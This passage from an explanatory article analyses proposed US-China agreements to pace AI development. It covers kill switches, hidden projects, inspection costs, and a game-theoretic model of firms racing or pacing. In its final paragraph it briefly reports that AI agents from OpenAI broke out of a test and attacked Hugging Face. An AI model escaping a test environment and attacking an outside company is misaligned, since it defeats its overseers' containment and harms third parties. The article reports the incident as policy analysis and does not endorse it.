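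The accumulated chips would still be dangerous if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much might make it ten times faster. Plan A therefore gives both governments kill switches for the data centres built after the agreement. If relations broke down, either could destroy the new chips, and a race would resume with roughly the computing power of 2029. In case the switches fail, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States build its data centres in Mongolia and China build its in Canada, so that each side could easily seize the other's.

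The kill switches address the cause of Gan's shrinking window, but a government would have to use them before its rival had disabled them or finished its takeoff. Using them would be a form of sabotage, but one the governments had agreed to, so it might be less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

### Could a hidden project win?

*Introducing Plan A* calculates that a country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips from inspectors would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's assumptions give a similar figure. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, 1.5 percent of the chips would do research at about 12 percent of the normal pace, so an 18-month takeoff would take about 12 years. This calculation doesn't account for better algorithms leaking to the hidden project, which Plan A's open research might make easier.

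AI Futures Project puts a hidden project's chance of victory in this scenario at less than 10 percent, because the project must both escape detection and advance fast enough, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. But that also depends on what happens if the project fails. The cheater may face a race if inspectors discover the project, but if it is only too slow, the cheater loses some chips and keeps the benefits of the agreement. Even a small chance of winning could then be worth pursuing, so the chance of discovery matters more for deterrence than the chance of victory. One reader also objected that cheating would help China even if its hidden project failed, since the agreement would slow American progress in the meantime.

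A single figure overstates the project members' confidence in these estimates. In *additional research for plan a*, they acknowledge that they had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Agreements can also break down over time. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but that the two countries stopped fully observing them in 2023 and the last one expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years by the essay's count. The essay concludes that the governments should finish their safety work within a decade or two, before politics or cheaper hardware undermines the agreement.

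### Who would accept the terms?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A avoids the hardest part of the negotiation. The plan attracts China by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to contain China. Both governments might fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should have more power afterwards.

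This objection is strongest when diffusion is slow. Under Plan A, the United States would give up only a temporary lead if China were going to catch up within a year anyway, but it would give up possible dominance if the gap were about to become permanent. In the second case, a government that expected to win safely would probably refuse. Kokotajlo replies that the United States can't expect to win safely, because a race would most likely end with nobody in control of the AI.

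Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the idea of making AI training public but calls Plan A only half a deal because it has no real decision procedures. For example, the two countries could see what each other was training and still disagree about whether it was safe to raise the limit. Without a rule for settling such disputes, either country could block all progress or leave the agreement.

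Richard Ngo worries that the project's description of a race with China may strengthen the belief that somebody can win it, according to Kokotajlo's summary of the objection for Lawfare. Kokotajlo thinks Ngo may be right, but his group chose the description because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms.

### What would inspectors learn?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), as Gan summarizes it, that rivals seldom limit their weapons because proving compliance requires transparency that can make them less secure. An inspector who checks what model a data centre is training may learn how to copy the model. A complete list of data centres would also help a government planning to bomb them.

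Gan's estimate of the burden of inspections counts only resources, not the loss of secrets. If that loss added a quarter to the burden, the agreement would end around month 12 under his formula, instead of month 18.9. If it added more than about three-quarters, the agreement couldn't start. A leader whose methods spread slowly has the most to lose from inspectors, which is another reason slow diffusion makes an agreement harder for it to accept.

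Some equipment could reveal less, for instance by confirming that a data centre is only serving customers without showing their queries. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues that research and government policy could reduce the cost of verification and the security concerns. But he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices used in sensitive areas, such as weapons. Governments might therefore agree to limit training in large data centres while still competing over military uses of the models they already have.

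### Could rivals slow down without a treaty?

Competitors might also restrain themselves simply because each fears a disaster. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than the fastest possible development. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

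Whether they pace depends on how large the risk is compared with the profits from racing. In this model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Safety advances at a fraction g of the maximum speed of development. If the hazard, or rate of disaster, is constant whenever development is ahead of safety, the results are:

| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
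|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.7, both firms would earn more by pacing, but each still races if it expects the other to race regardless. If safety research advanced faster, at 0.75 of the maximum speed, the limits would halve to 0.25 and 0.5, so permanent racing would no longer be stable at a hazard of 0.7. Progress in safety therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as well as directly reducing the risk.

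No court or inspector enforces restraint in the model. In one equilibrium, both firms hold back because each expects that if it races once, the other will race forever. In another, the leader slows down to let the follower race and catch up, and then both hold back. The leader gives up its lead for a safer future, but the sacrifice is wasted if the follower never intends to slow down. In one of the paper's examples, slowing down against such a rival earns the leader about 1.5 percent less than continuing to race.

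Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide a new model until it deploys it. The longer this lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. Firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is if the hazard is above the upper limit, but can't sustain it below the lower limit even if they disclose new models immediately. Between the two limits, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long.

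The paper is mainly about competition between firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may apply to the United States and China. In the model, both players have the same research speed and view of the risk, which is optimistic for two governments. But the result about lags is relevant to both kinds of race. A company that uses its best model internally for months makes an informal slowdown harder to sustain, even if the company doesn't intend to break the slowdown.

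### Who is calling for a slower pace?

Support for slowing down has grown quickly inside the AI industry. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition calling for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate the slowdown internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Dario Amodei called in September for companies to pace frontier AI development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. Fudenberg and Koh also cite an open letter, possibly the same petition, in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

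If those tools made inspections cheaper, they could determine whether an agreement is possible. In Gan's example, changing the price of inspections changes the final date more than almost anything else he varies.

Some critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established AI companies, and others expect restraint to help China. Roussel and colleagues report that after a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute objected that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the Chinese company Alibaba had announced plans to pursue superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion. This objection is a good argument against an indefinite American pause, but not against a pause that China joins and inspectors can verify.

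The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Talks could help them agree on what counts as a dangerous project and how to warn each other about one. To sustain a pause like Gan's, they would also have to let inspectors into data centres and be ready to respond within months to what the inspectors found.

Kokotajlo now thinks *AI 2040* should have put serious domestic regulation before the agreement with China. He argues that American voters want rules for their own reasons, and that China would be more likely to join a system that already worked in the United States. After AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face in July, he raised his estimate of the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A from 15 to 18 percent, and lowered his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30 to 20 percent.
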